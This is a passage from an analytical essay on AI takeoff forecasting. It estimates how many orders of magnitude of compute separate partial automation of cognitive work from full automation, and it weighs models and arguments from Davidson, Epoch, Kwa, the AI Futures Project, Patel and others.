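| Length of training examples | More than 5 | 2 |
| Compute needed in different fields | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
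| Compute needed for different levels of skill in one field | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size in animals | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size in humans | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The largest training run of 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Davidson's median requirement for full automation was 10^36 FLOP, so the gap could be at most about 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson also doubted that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could do 20% of cognitive tasks, which lowered that limit to about nine.

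Language benchmarks provided the evidence on the gap across different fields. Extrapolated scores for GPT models suggested that the first benchmark would pass 90% four to five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute before the last. Davidson reduced this to three OOMs to allow for better training methods and to exclude a benchmark that closely resembled the models' training. He then added two because paid work is more varied than language tests. Within a single field, GPT-3 had used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more such jumps would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. In Go, progress from intermediate amateur level to that of the world's best player took only one to three OOMs.

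The human-brain estimate is based on studies in which a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 such steps, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, a tenfold larger model takes two OOMs more compute. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do.

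The last line of evidence concerns how tasks combine into jobs. Suppose there are 100 small tasks, each job needs 90 of them, and handing over part of a job is impractical until AI can do 80 of its 90. AI would then automate almost nothing until it could do most of the small tasks, and almost everything soon afterwards. This argument for a narrow gap looks weaker than it did in 2023, because models already do separable parts of many jobs but can do hardly any whole jobs.

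The five numerical guesses, weighted as in the table, average 4.2 OOMs, close to Davidson's best guess of four. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts the top of the range at nine OOMs rather than eight. Davidson's best guess for the gap also depends on how much compute full automation needs. It would fall to two or three OOMs if full automation needed only 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and rise to five or six if it needed 10^38 or more.

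*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to the averaging. The gap is the distance between the tasks that are easiest for AI and the ones that are hardest, so the reviewer considers it a category error to estimate it using evidence from within one field. AI passed the best humans at Go while it could not do most other work at all. Comparisons of IQ or brain size are relevant to general ability, but they leave out the differences between fields, so they can only give lower bounds. If one argument shows that a gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least five, the sensible conclusion is at least five, not an average of 3.5. The reviewer adds that the sources of difficulty can add up. If the hardest language task needs four OOMs more than the easiest, and learning by trial and error requires another four, the whole gap could exceed eight.

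This criticism seems right, and it raises the starting estimate from four OOMs to five or more. The reviewer still thought takeoff could easily be faster than in Davidson's model, because a new method like chain-of-thought prompting might suddenly let models do the remaining tasks. Such a jump would narrow the gap, and comparing brain sizes could not predict it.

### The gap as a fraction of the distance left

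Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation would affect the economy, defines the gap relative to the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to full automation. Its gap fraction is

φ = (OOMs from 20% automation to 100%) / (OOMs from the best current model to 100%)

The default is 0.55 and the recommended range is 0.4 to 0.8. With a requirement of 10^36.5 and a largest run of 5 × 10^25, the default gives a gap of 5.9 OOMs. Lowering the requirement automatically narrows the gap, which fits Davidson's view that a lower requirement and a narrower gap go together.

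The evidence for 0.55 is thin, as the paper admits. Some studies had predicted substantial automation within a decade, and a decade of growth in training compute at recent rates is about five orders of magnitude (OOMs). If AI reaches 20% after five of the 11 OOMs, six remain, and 6/11 is 0.55. For the low end, the paper supposes that two OOMs of compute could take AI from an insignificant share of the economy to half of it. For the high end, it supposes that AI starts to automate more work after another two OOMs.

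Models may have reached 20% much sooner than that. If they did so *x* OOMs above the models of late 2024, the fraction implies

gap = *x* × φ / (1 − φ)

With *x* at two, the default gives a gap of 2.4 OOMs, and the recommended range gives 1.3 to 8. But *GATE* sets the fraction for a world in which 20% was five OOMs away, and the technology need not follow the same ratio if it was only two. So *GATE* is convenient for running simulations but doesn't provide an independent estimate of the gap.

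### Using two generations of models

If one model does a share *a*₁ of the work at effective compute *C*₁, and a later one does *a*₂ at *C*₂, the slope between them is

*m* = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) / (log₁₀ *C*₂ − log₁₀ *C*₁)

If the share rises evenly by *m* percentage points per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute, the gap from 20% to 100% is 80/*m* OOMs. At ten points per OOM, the gap is eight OOMs, and at 40 points it is two. The gap can't be calculated from a single share, because one share doesn't determine *m*.

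The table applies the method to four pairs of figures. The shares in the first two rows are rough estimates from different sources, while each of the last two rows uses one measure throughout. Effective compute grows 12x a year in every row. The last column stops at 99% because it uses a logistic curve, explained below, which never reaches 100%.

| What the share measures | Earlier | Later | OOMs between | Gap if the share rises evenly | Gap to 99% on a logistic curve |
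|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research that models could do | 2.5%, late 2024 | 30%, late 2026 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| All cognitive work that models could do | 1%, late 2024 | 18%, late 2026 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| Projects passed on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Research at Anthropic that Claude leads | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

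The estimates range from less than one OOM to more than nine. Anthropic's figures give by far the narrowest gap, but they measure how people used Claude. If the share rose over those five months because researchers learned to hand over work that models could already do, the slope is too steep. The Remote Labor Index measures performance directly, but it covers only self-contained projects, and evaluators have had time to learn how to get the most out of the models.

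Errors in the first row matter even more. For AI research, the plausible range was 1% to 10% in late 2024 and is 15% to 45% now. If the share rises evenly, a rise from 1% to 45% would imply a gap of 3.6 OOMs, and a rise from 10% to 15% would imply a gap of 32 OOMs. Both pairings are unlikely, since someone who rates models generously probably does so both times. But even a rise from 5% to 25%, well inside both ranges, gives a gap of eight OOMs. If effective compute grew 50x a year instead of 12x, every gap in the table would be 1.6 times as wide but would take the same time to cross.

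The standard of quality also has to stay fixed. Across the 41 models that Mertens and colleagues tested, work was at least minimally sufficient on 60% of tasks but superior on only 27%. A forecaster who used a lenient standard for the later models and a strict one for the earlier ones could mistake the difference in standards for an order of magnitude of progress.

### Three shapes for the curve

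The slope method measures the part of the curve that models have already reached, but the gap depends on the part they haven't. *GATE* assumes that the share of tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. This simple assumption is hard to believe at low shares, because a straight line through 2.5% at 10^27 and 30% at 10^29 reaches zero just below 10^27, and models weaker than that did some useful work.

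A logistic curve, like the one METR fits to success rates, is S-shaped and rises fastest at 50%. The log-odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), grow at a constant rate. Going from 2.5% to 30% adds 2.8 to the log-odds, or 1.4 per OOM. At that rate, going from 20% to 99% adds 6.0 and takes 4.2 OOMs.

The share of tasks that models can do unaided could plausibly follow an S-curve as training compute grows. In Merali's experiment, the quality of models' unaided work rose by half a point per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute. If this continues, task scores are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of one point, and work has to score 5 to be usable, then 16% of tasks pass when the average is 4. Over the next four OOMs, the share rises to 31%, 50%, 69% and 84%. It rises fastest when the average is near 5, because many tasks are then close to the passing score.

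A third possibility is that AI automates the easy tasks quickly and then faces a long tail of harder ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the automated share from time horizons, by counting the research hours spent on tasks shorter than a model's horizon. If task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very long tasks take up much of the time, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. If each doubling also requires the same multiple of compute, then so does each OOM of compute. If the automated share rises from 2.5% to 30% over two OOMs, each OOM automates 15% of the work that remained before it.

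All three curves below pass through 2.5% at 10^27 and 30% at 10^29.

| Curve | Share at 10^30 | Share at 10^31 | OOMs from 30% to 90% | OOMs from 30% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rise | 44% | 58% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Logistic | 64% | 88% | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Constant fraction of the remainder | 41% | 50% | 11.7 | 25.6 |

The same two observations are thus compatible with a remaining gap of four OOMs or of 26. At high shares, each OOM on the logistic curve also removes a constant fraction of the remaining work, but that fraction is about 76%. The logistic curve assumes that the hardest tasks lie about as far above the middling ones as the easiest lie below them. Current models have covered only the lower half of the curve, so their record can't confirm this symmetry.

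An ordinary logistic curve never reaches 100%, so the AI Futures Model sets the ceiling of its coding curve at 105%, which makes the curve cross 100% at a finite level of compute. With the slope above, full automation comes 3.2 OOMs of compute after 20% automation, sooner than the ordinary logistic curve reaches 99%. Kwa considers the 105% somewhat arbitrary, and it's hard to see what evidence could support it over 101% or 120%.

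### Kwa's model

The logistic curve is central to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The share of AI research that AI can automate is

*a* = 1 / (1 + (*E*₅₀ / *C*)^*v*)

where *C* is the effective compute of the best model, *E*₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of the research, and *v* sets how steeply the share rises. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes a factor of e^(1/*v*) in effective compute. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, which makes that factor somewhere between 4.5 and 67.

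Automation then feeds back into progress. Algorithmic efficiency *S* grows each year by

(*L* / (1 − *a*))^α × *K*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and *K* is physical compute. Dividing *L* by 1 − *a* multiplies labour by the uplift from automation. The exponents α and ζ control how much extra labour and compute help, and β controls how quickly improvements become harder to find. Kwa made several deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others.

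To set the starting share, Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. This measure is generous because it counts time saved on tasks that people still do. The slope is an educated guess, and Kwa's colleague David Rein would raise the lower end of the range for 1/*v* from 1.5 to 2.1. Going from 20% to 99% takes 3.9 OOMs at the low end of Kwa's range, 7.4 at the midpoint and 10.9 at the high end. The midpoint gap is much wider than the 4.2 OOMs from the two-generation estimate for AI research, whose slope corresponds to a 1/*v* of 1.6, near the steep end of the range.

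Uplift in two different years can supply the slope. Suppose AI could do 20% of the research at the start of 2025 and uplift was 1.6x a year later, which corresponds to AI doing 37.5% of it. The log-odds rose by 0.88 in that year. In Kwa's model effective compute initially grows 13x a year, so the gap from 20% to 99% would be 7.6 OOMs. If uplift was 1.8x instead, the same calculation gives 5.7 OOMs. Surveys and trials can't yet distinguish 1.6x from 1.8x, so uplift data may not give tighter estimates than time horizons do.

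In Kwa's simulations, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. The date depends most on the slope and on β. The share of research that depends on labour instead of compute matters much less, partly because labour and compute both grow quickly. The date stays before 2036 unless 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date is about 2034. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both a shallow slope and a high β, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

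These results are more certain than the inputs justify. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and hasn't tested it against past data, which would be difficult because AI automated so little research before 2025. The simulations vary the slope *v* within a chosen range but always assume a logistic curve, so they won't reveal a long tail if the true curve has one.

### Why the tail could be long

The best argument for a long tail is that the remaining tasks differ in kind from the ones models have mastered. Programming and mathematics give quick, clear feedback. A manager who decides which product to develop may wait two years to learn whether the decision was good, and even then can't see what would have happened otherwise. If models must learn such judgment from real outcomes, the length of training examples matters again. Going from ten-second examples to month-long ones takes about five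 orders of magnitude more compute. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, which suggests that judgment lags behind coding.

Many tasks also need more reliability than models have. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one case out of ten and a hospital would accept one in a thousand. The error rate has to halve almost seven times. If each halving takes as much compute as doubling a time horizon, or 0.32 to 0.63 OOMs, the improvement in reliability alone takes two to four OOMs, even though the model can already do the task.

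Missing data could hold back the automation of other work. A lawyer who knows which judge dislikes which argument may never have written this down, and extra compute can't extract information absent from the training data. Developers could pay experts to record what they know, as they already do in some fields, but the remaining fields are smaller and more numerous, so each new dataset would automate less work.

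Targeted training may also have inflated the slope. Developers choose tasks that are valuable and easy to check, then build training exercises for them. If half of the rise in AI research, from 2.5% to 30%, came from targeted training that can't be repeated elsewhere, the even-rise slope falls from 14 points per OOM to seven, and the gap widens from 5.8 OOMs to 11.6. Mertens and colleagues found that among models released at the same time, larger ones did better on short tasks but only modestly better on longer ones. Newer models improved on long tasks much faster, so most of that progress seems to have come from changes in training, and scaling up alone might not continue it.

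Part of the tail could have economic causes. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models the automation of visual tasks such as inspection. It finds that for most tasks worth automating, it is cheapest to have AI do the predictable part and people do the rest, which then doesn't count as readily automated. But it also finds that spreading development costs across many users makes more tasks worth automating and favours higher rates of automation. A general language model spreads its costs over millions of users, so evidence from specialised vision systems probably exaggerates this part of the tail.

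### Why it could be short

People who expect a short tail point out that different jobs use many of the same skills. A model that learns to detect its own mistakes when programming may also detect them when drafting a contract. If models can't do most of the remaining tasks because they lack a few such skills, improving those skills would automate many tasks at once, much as in Davidson's example with 90 shared tasks per job.

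Mertens and colleagues found that improvement was broad and gradual across models of different sizes and ages. The task length at which newer models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is fairly good evidence that progress so far has not been confined to a few favoured tasks, though all the tasks they used were at least partly text-based and suitable for language models.

Some supposed limits have also fallen quickly. In July 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that models struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, which has them play a complex board game repeatedly. The models' scores stayed roughly flat and well below those of expert humans. After GPT-6 Astra was released later that year, Epoch AI reported average scores above the median human's and occasional scores as good as the best human's. The newer models may play better from the start without learning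 more between games. Even so, the long-tail view gave no reason to expect such a jump within months.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, had models compete to speed up a training run. Its earlier agents had struggled to come up with new ideas. Among the newer models, the better ones chose better experiments and carried them out more carefully. Choosing experiments is the kind of judgment that is supposed to lie in the tail. But the models got quick feedback on each attempt, so the result is weak evidence about decisions whose consequences take years to appear.

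### Revenue before full automation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the money AI was already earning favoured a gradual takeoff. On the gradual view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they earn much less, between $10 million and $10 trillion. Suppose that, on the fast view, each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be the last before the jump. At $1 billion a year, two of the six steps have passed without a jump, which rules out a third of the fast view's probability and shifts the odds towards a gradual takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor is three, which turns even odds into a 75% chance of a gradual takeoff, and at $1 trillion it is six.

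One objection is that people who expected a fast takeoff didn't have to spread their probability this way. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and machines had been doing some of it for decades, so revenue of $1 billion should have surprised no one. Christiano replied that any view about takeoff has to include some limit on what earlier AI can earn. Someone who puts the limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion will see evidence against their view only as revenue passes through that range, but they should be able to explain why AI could earn $1 trillion and not $10 trillion.

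Christiano's argument is good evidence against the narrowest gaps, in which AI would be nearly useless until shortly before it could do everything, but much weaker evidence on whether the gap is four orders of magnitude or eight. Revenue of $100 billion is only 0.2% of the world's labour income, though it understates the value of the work if competition has driven down the price of automated tasks.

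### Observations that would separate the curves

If effective compute grows 12x a year, the best models will reach 10^30 effective FLOP in late 2027. If they can then do about 64% of AI research, the logistic curve fits best. A share of 41% to 44% would fit either an even rise or a long tail, since no current measure is accurate to within three points. Telling those two apart would probably take another one or two orders of magnitude of effective compute, unless researchers find more direct tests.

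One such test is to keep a fixed list of tasks, including some that every model fails, and score each generation of models by the same standard. If the log-odds of success rise equally fast on easy and hard tasks, the short-tail view gains support. If the same hard tasks stay near zero while the rest approach 100%, the tail is long. Some tasks should come from fields for which developers have built no training exercises, since progress there would show how far general skills carry over. Kwa suggests giving older models the work people now give newer ones, which would show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from people using them better. Companies could also list what they automate each year and how many hours people still spend on the rest.

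Until such results exist, the logistic estimate of about four OOMs from 20% to 99% of cognitive work is a reasonable starting point. On that curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 1.5 OOMs more, and the arguments about untested judgment and targeted training also raise the estimate. Broad progress and the speed at which models have overcome some apparent limits lower it, though probably by less. The best guess for the whole gap is therefore five OOMs, with a range from two to ten, which puts the requirement for all cognitive work at about 10^34 effective FLOP. For AI research, where models already do perhaps 30% to 40% of the work, three to four OOMs would be enough to reach 99%.

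## Updating arrival and takeoff together

The estimates so far put the automation gap at about five OOMs and the full-automation requirement at about 10^34 effective FLOP. Either could be wrong by several OOMs. A forecaster who revises the two separately will give weight to combinations inconsistent with what today's models can do. A small grid with illustrative round numbers shows how to revise them together.

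### A grid of nine combinations

Suppose the requirement *R* is 10^31, 10^33 or 10^36, the gap *W* is two, four or eight OOMs, and the best models are at 10^29. If the automation share *a* rises evenly from 20% to 100%, each combination predicts a share for today's models:

*a* = 1 − 0.8 × (log₁₀ *R* − 29) / *W*

Below 20%, we again assume that each doubling of the share takes the same number of OOMs, and that going from 1% to 20% takes half as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%.

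| Requirement | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 10^33 | under 1% | 20% | 60% |
| 10^36 | under 1% | under 1% | 30% |

If models can do 20% to 30% of cognitive work, only the three combinations on the diagonal are consistent with that. Those below it, with a late arrival after a fast takeoff, imply that AI should still be almost useless. Those above it, with an early arrival after a slow takeoff, imply that models should already do more than 30%. For example, if full automation requires 10^31 and the gap is eight OOMs, takeoff would have begun at 10^23, and models would already do 80% of the work.

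At one OOM a year, the surviving combinations give arrival in two, four and seven years, and takeoffs of two, four and eight years. The numbers nearly match because the models have already reached the start of takeoff or gone past it. From then on,

years to arrival = years of takeoff − years since models reached 20%

This is true for any curve and any prior beliefs. Someone who thinks AI has just reached 20% automation and will reach full automation by 2029 has to expect a takeoff of about two years. To expect a ten-year takeoff, they would have to expect full automation after 2029.

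Prior beliefs still determine how likely each combination is. If a forecaster starts with equal probabilities for all nine, each requirement has a one-in-three chance both before and after the observation of what models can do, and so does each gap. But after the observation, a forecaster who learned either the requirement or the gap would also know the other.

A forecaster with firmer views learns more. Suppose they give the three requirements probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, in rising order, and the three gaps 20%, 60% and 20%, and treat the two as independent. The combination they thought most likely, 10^36 with a gap of four OOMs, implies a share under 1%, so it is ruled out. The three remaining combinations, in rising order of requirement, now have probabilities of 6%, 56% and 38%. The average wait for arrival falls from 5.6 years to 5.0, while the average takeoff lengthens from 4.4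 years to 5.4. So evidence that AI is further along than expected can bring arrival closer and make takeoff slower on average, even though an early arrival still goes with a fast takeoff.

### When the link is weaker

The best guess for all cognitive work was a little under 20%, so takeoff may not have begun. In that case arrival comes after a wait for the 20% mark plus the whole takeoff. If the wait and the takeoff are independent, with standard deviations σ_w and σ_T in years, the correlation between the arrival time and the length of takeoff is

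σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_w²)

The correlation is 1 when the wait is known exactly, 0.71 when the wait is as uncertain as the takeoff, and 0.45 when it is twice as uncertain. In 2020, when models did hardly any paid work, the wait could have been five years or fifty, so it was consistent to expect a late arrival and a fast takeoff. Today the wait is probably short. Even if the true share is only 10%, under the grid's rule the 20% mark is half an OOM away if the gap is four OOMs and just under one OOM away if the gap is eight.

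Changes in growth cause a different difficulty. They leave the subtraction above intact, but a given arrival date no longer reveals how wide the gap is. If the pace of progress doubles every year from now on, a remaining gap of *G* OOMs takes

log₂(1 + 0.69 × *G* / *g*) years

where *g* is today's growth in OOMs a year. The table compares this with steady growth, and with growth that drops to half an OOM a year after three years. Each entry gives the years to arrival and then the years of takeoff.

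| Requirement and gap | Steady growth | Pace doubles every year | Growth halves after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31, 2 OOMs | 2 and 2 | 1.3 and 1.3 | 2 and 2 |
| 10^33, 4 OOMs | 4 and 4 | 1.9 and 1.9 | 5 and 5 |
| 10^36, 8 OOMs | 7 and 8 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 11 and 12 |

Full automation could arrive in about two years because the gap is narrow and growth is steady, or because the gap is twice as wide and growth is accelerating. The difference affects how much warning people get. With a four-OOM gap and a pace of growth that doubles every year, models take 15 months to go from doing 20% of the work to 60%, and only eight more to reach 100%.

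Both kinds of change are plausible. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, not counting help from AI. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that AI will increasingly speed up researchers, and calculates that if this acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

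Most of the disagreement about arrival dates is about future acceleration, because acceleration that has already happened changes the date less. At 12x a year, a gap of five OOMs takes 4.6 years to cross, which puts arrival in mid-2031. If growth has actually been twice as fast since October 2025, the best models gained 3.4 OOMs in the past two years rather than 2.2, so the observed rise in the automation share took more compute than it seemed to. If the estimated gap widens in proportion, it becomes 7.9 OOMs, which takes 3.7 years to cross at the doubled rate. Arrival then comes only one year earlier, in mid-2030. If the pace keeps doubling every year, arrival moves to late 2028.

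### Adding the slope

An estimate of what older models could do narrows the grid further, because the remaining combinations predict very different shares of cognitive work for those models. Two years ago the best models were at about 10^27 and could do perhaps 1% of cognitive work.

| Requirement and gap | Share at 10^27 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31, 2 OOMs | 0.05% | 33% | 2% |
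| 10^33, 4 OOMs | 1% | 33% | 87% |
| 10^36, 8 OOMs | 9% | 33% | 11% |

The last column assumes that the 1% estimate could easily be off by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The narrow gap's probability falls the most, because a narrow gap implies that models went from being nearly useless to doing a fifth of all cognitive work in two years. If the estimate for the older models were 3%, the four-OOM and eight-OOM gaps would be about equally likely.

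However, this result depends on having only three shapes of curve to choose from. Another curve could match the four-OOM combination until models do 60% of the work, at 10^31, and then need five more OOMs for the rest. It would fit both observations exactly but put arrival seven years away instead of four. The slope is therefore good evidence against a very narrow gap, but it does almost nothing to rule out a long tail of hard tasks.

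### The AI Futures Project's filter

The best-known recent revision works much like the grid, but it is far more detailed and uses a different observation. Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They kept the AI Futures Model's settings and their uncertainty about those settings, and selected the simulated histories that matched this figure in November 2026.

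They then looked at when those histories reached a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The median date was February 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 moved the dates later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the rise in most of the histories that match only the November figure. Adding a slope had a similar effect in the grid, where it ruled out the fastest takeoff.

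The filter treats 1.7x as a fact, which is hard to justify when the model found it so surprising. In August, the group's most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November. Suppose the chance was exactly 4%, and that an assessment like METR's would report such a figure one time in ten when the truth was lower. The chance that the speed-up is real is then

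0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 29%

If a false report happens only one time in fifty, the chance rises to 68%. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x, so false reports can't be very rare. A forecaster could also conclude that the model gave too low a probability to what was reported, and Lifland and colleagues look for mistakes in it. But if the model is wrong, the dates in its surviving histories are doubtful too.

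Those histories also assume a lot about what AI can already do. In the median history, AI in September 2026 matched a typical human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. This is hard to believe, because METR found that AI still needed people to contribute much to the most important parts of training. The February date therefore depends on a generous estimate of the share of research that AI can currently do, though outsiders can partly check that share.

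Lifland and colleagues compare the filter with several simpler methods, none of which includes further acceleration from automation.

| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra uplift that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
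| Uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic over the same months, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The method based on automation levels relies on the steep rise in research led by Claude, which may partly reflect changing habits. The method based on reported uplift relies on estimates from staff, who probably exaggerate, yet it gives the latest date. Still, all the methods give dates in 2027 or 2028, and only a large error in the shared data would move those dates to the mid-2030s.

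The forecasters all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have overreacted and now expect superintelligence in 2027. Only three months earlier, in August, the forecasters were very uncertain even about the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. Lifland and colleagues reported 10th to 90th percentile ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

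### How much is AI really helping?

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the speed-up. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips for experiments, so experiment compute has very likely grown faster than its old trend. Under Redwood Research's model, doubling experiment compute relative to that trend would raise the overall pace by 1.24x with no extra help from AI.

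Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The calculation treats a hundred times as many people as equal to a tenfold speed-up. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, giving up 40% of headcount corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3x, enough to raise the overall pace by 10% to 12%.

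The question is better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would lose. But it compares the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speed-up is nearly 2x and the overall pace rises by a factor of about 1.3, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration. Someone who accepts this estimate should put AI's current share of research lower than Lifland and colleagues do, and should therefore expect slower progress and a later date for full automation.

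### From AI research to all other work

A correct date for automated AI research would not tell us when AI can do everything else. Lifland and colleagues also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give a 35% to 65% chance that it arrives before 2028. If the remaining gap is five OOMs, closing it by then would take growth of about 4.7 OOMs a year, more than four times the rate behind the 12x figure. Their forecast therefore requires either a much smaller gap or much more acceleration.

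Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence about this last step. People who expect a late arrival often think that AI will automate its own research and then wait for data from fields where experience is slow or expensive to collect. Nothing METR found at Anthropic should change their minds. In the grid's terms, they expect a long tail, which neither the current share nor the slope can rule out. This is the strongest reason to doubt a 2027 date for automating all cognitive work.

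Patel used to share some of this scepticism, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which it can measure, while mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs.

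Patel (2026) hasn't raised his estimate of what models can do in the rest of the economy. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he calls them worse than humans at almost everything and notes that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. At one OOM a year, the six years between those models amount to about six OOMs. If research is automated two years from now, with models at 10^31, a requirement of 10^33 would be met four months later and one of 10^36 ten months later, so the length of the tail would hardly affect the date.

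One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that general methods spread to other tasks. The Transformer was invented for translation, and reasoning models were developed on school mathematics and simple code, but both proved useful far beyond those tasks. He also cites a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The improvements in data came mainly from filtering it and generating synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

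This is a fair answer for pretraining. It is less convincing for the work of a manager or a negotiator, where the missing information may not be in any dataset, in which case filtering can't recover it. Patel's date for AI research has much better support than his date for every other field.

### Whether progress will keep accelerating

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI research being automated soon, because AI already helps more than he expected and is improving faster. He updates only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point with no increase in compute. The explosion requires a loop in which more capable models do more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models.

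Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had thought. Models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, and the research labour they supplied rose by more than he would have expected from that gain. The link from labour to total effort has changed little. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithmic improvements may also appear only when developers train larger models, so a fixed stock of chips could hold progress back.

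A cap of that kind would more easily rule out Patel's forecast of six OOMs in a year than a forecast of full automation by 2030. Progress three times as fast as the 12x rate would close a five-OOM gap about a year and a half after the speed-up begins. If research is automated in 2028, all cognitive work could still follow by 2030.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed on the same question in a debate that Patel hosted in November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks there is too little evidence for such a strong feedback loop. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that remaining weaknesses, such as needing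 far more data than people do, will then "melt away" as progress accelerates.

On the grid, a high compute requirement alone can't easily explain Erdil's median of 2040. At one OOM a year, models would reach 10^43 in 14 years, which is beyond Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. If the requirement is 10^36, growth would have to average half an OOM a year to reach it in 2040. His median therefore fits best with a long tail and slower growth once spending on chips can no longer multiply every year. His forecast may also include physical work, which the full-automation requirement leaves out. Erdil, too, has shortened his timeline considerably. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and a colleague expected AGI to take another three decades.

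In 2023, Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That would leave hardly any time for a gradual takeoff, so even someone who expected one has reason to consider a fast takeoff more likely if they think superintelligence will arrive early.

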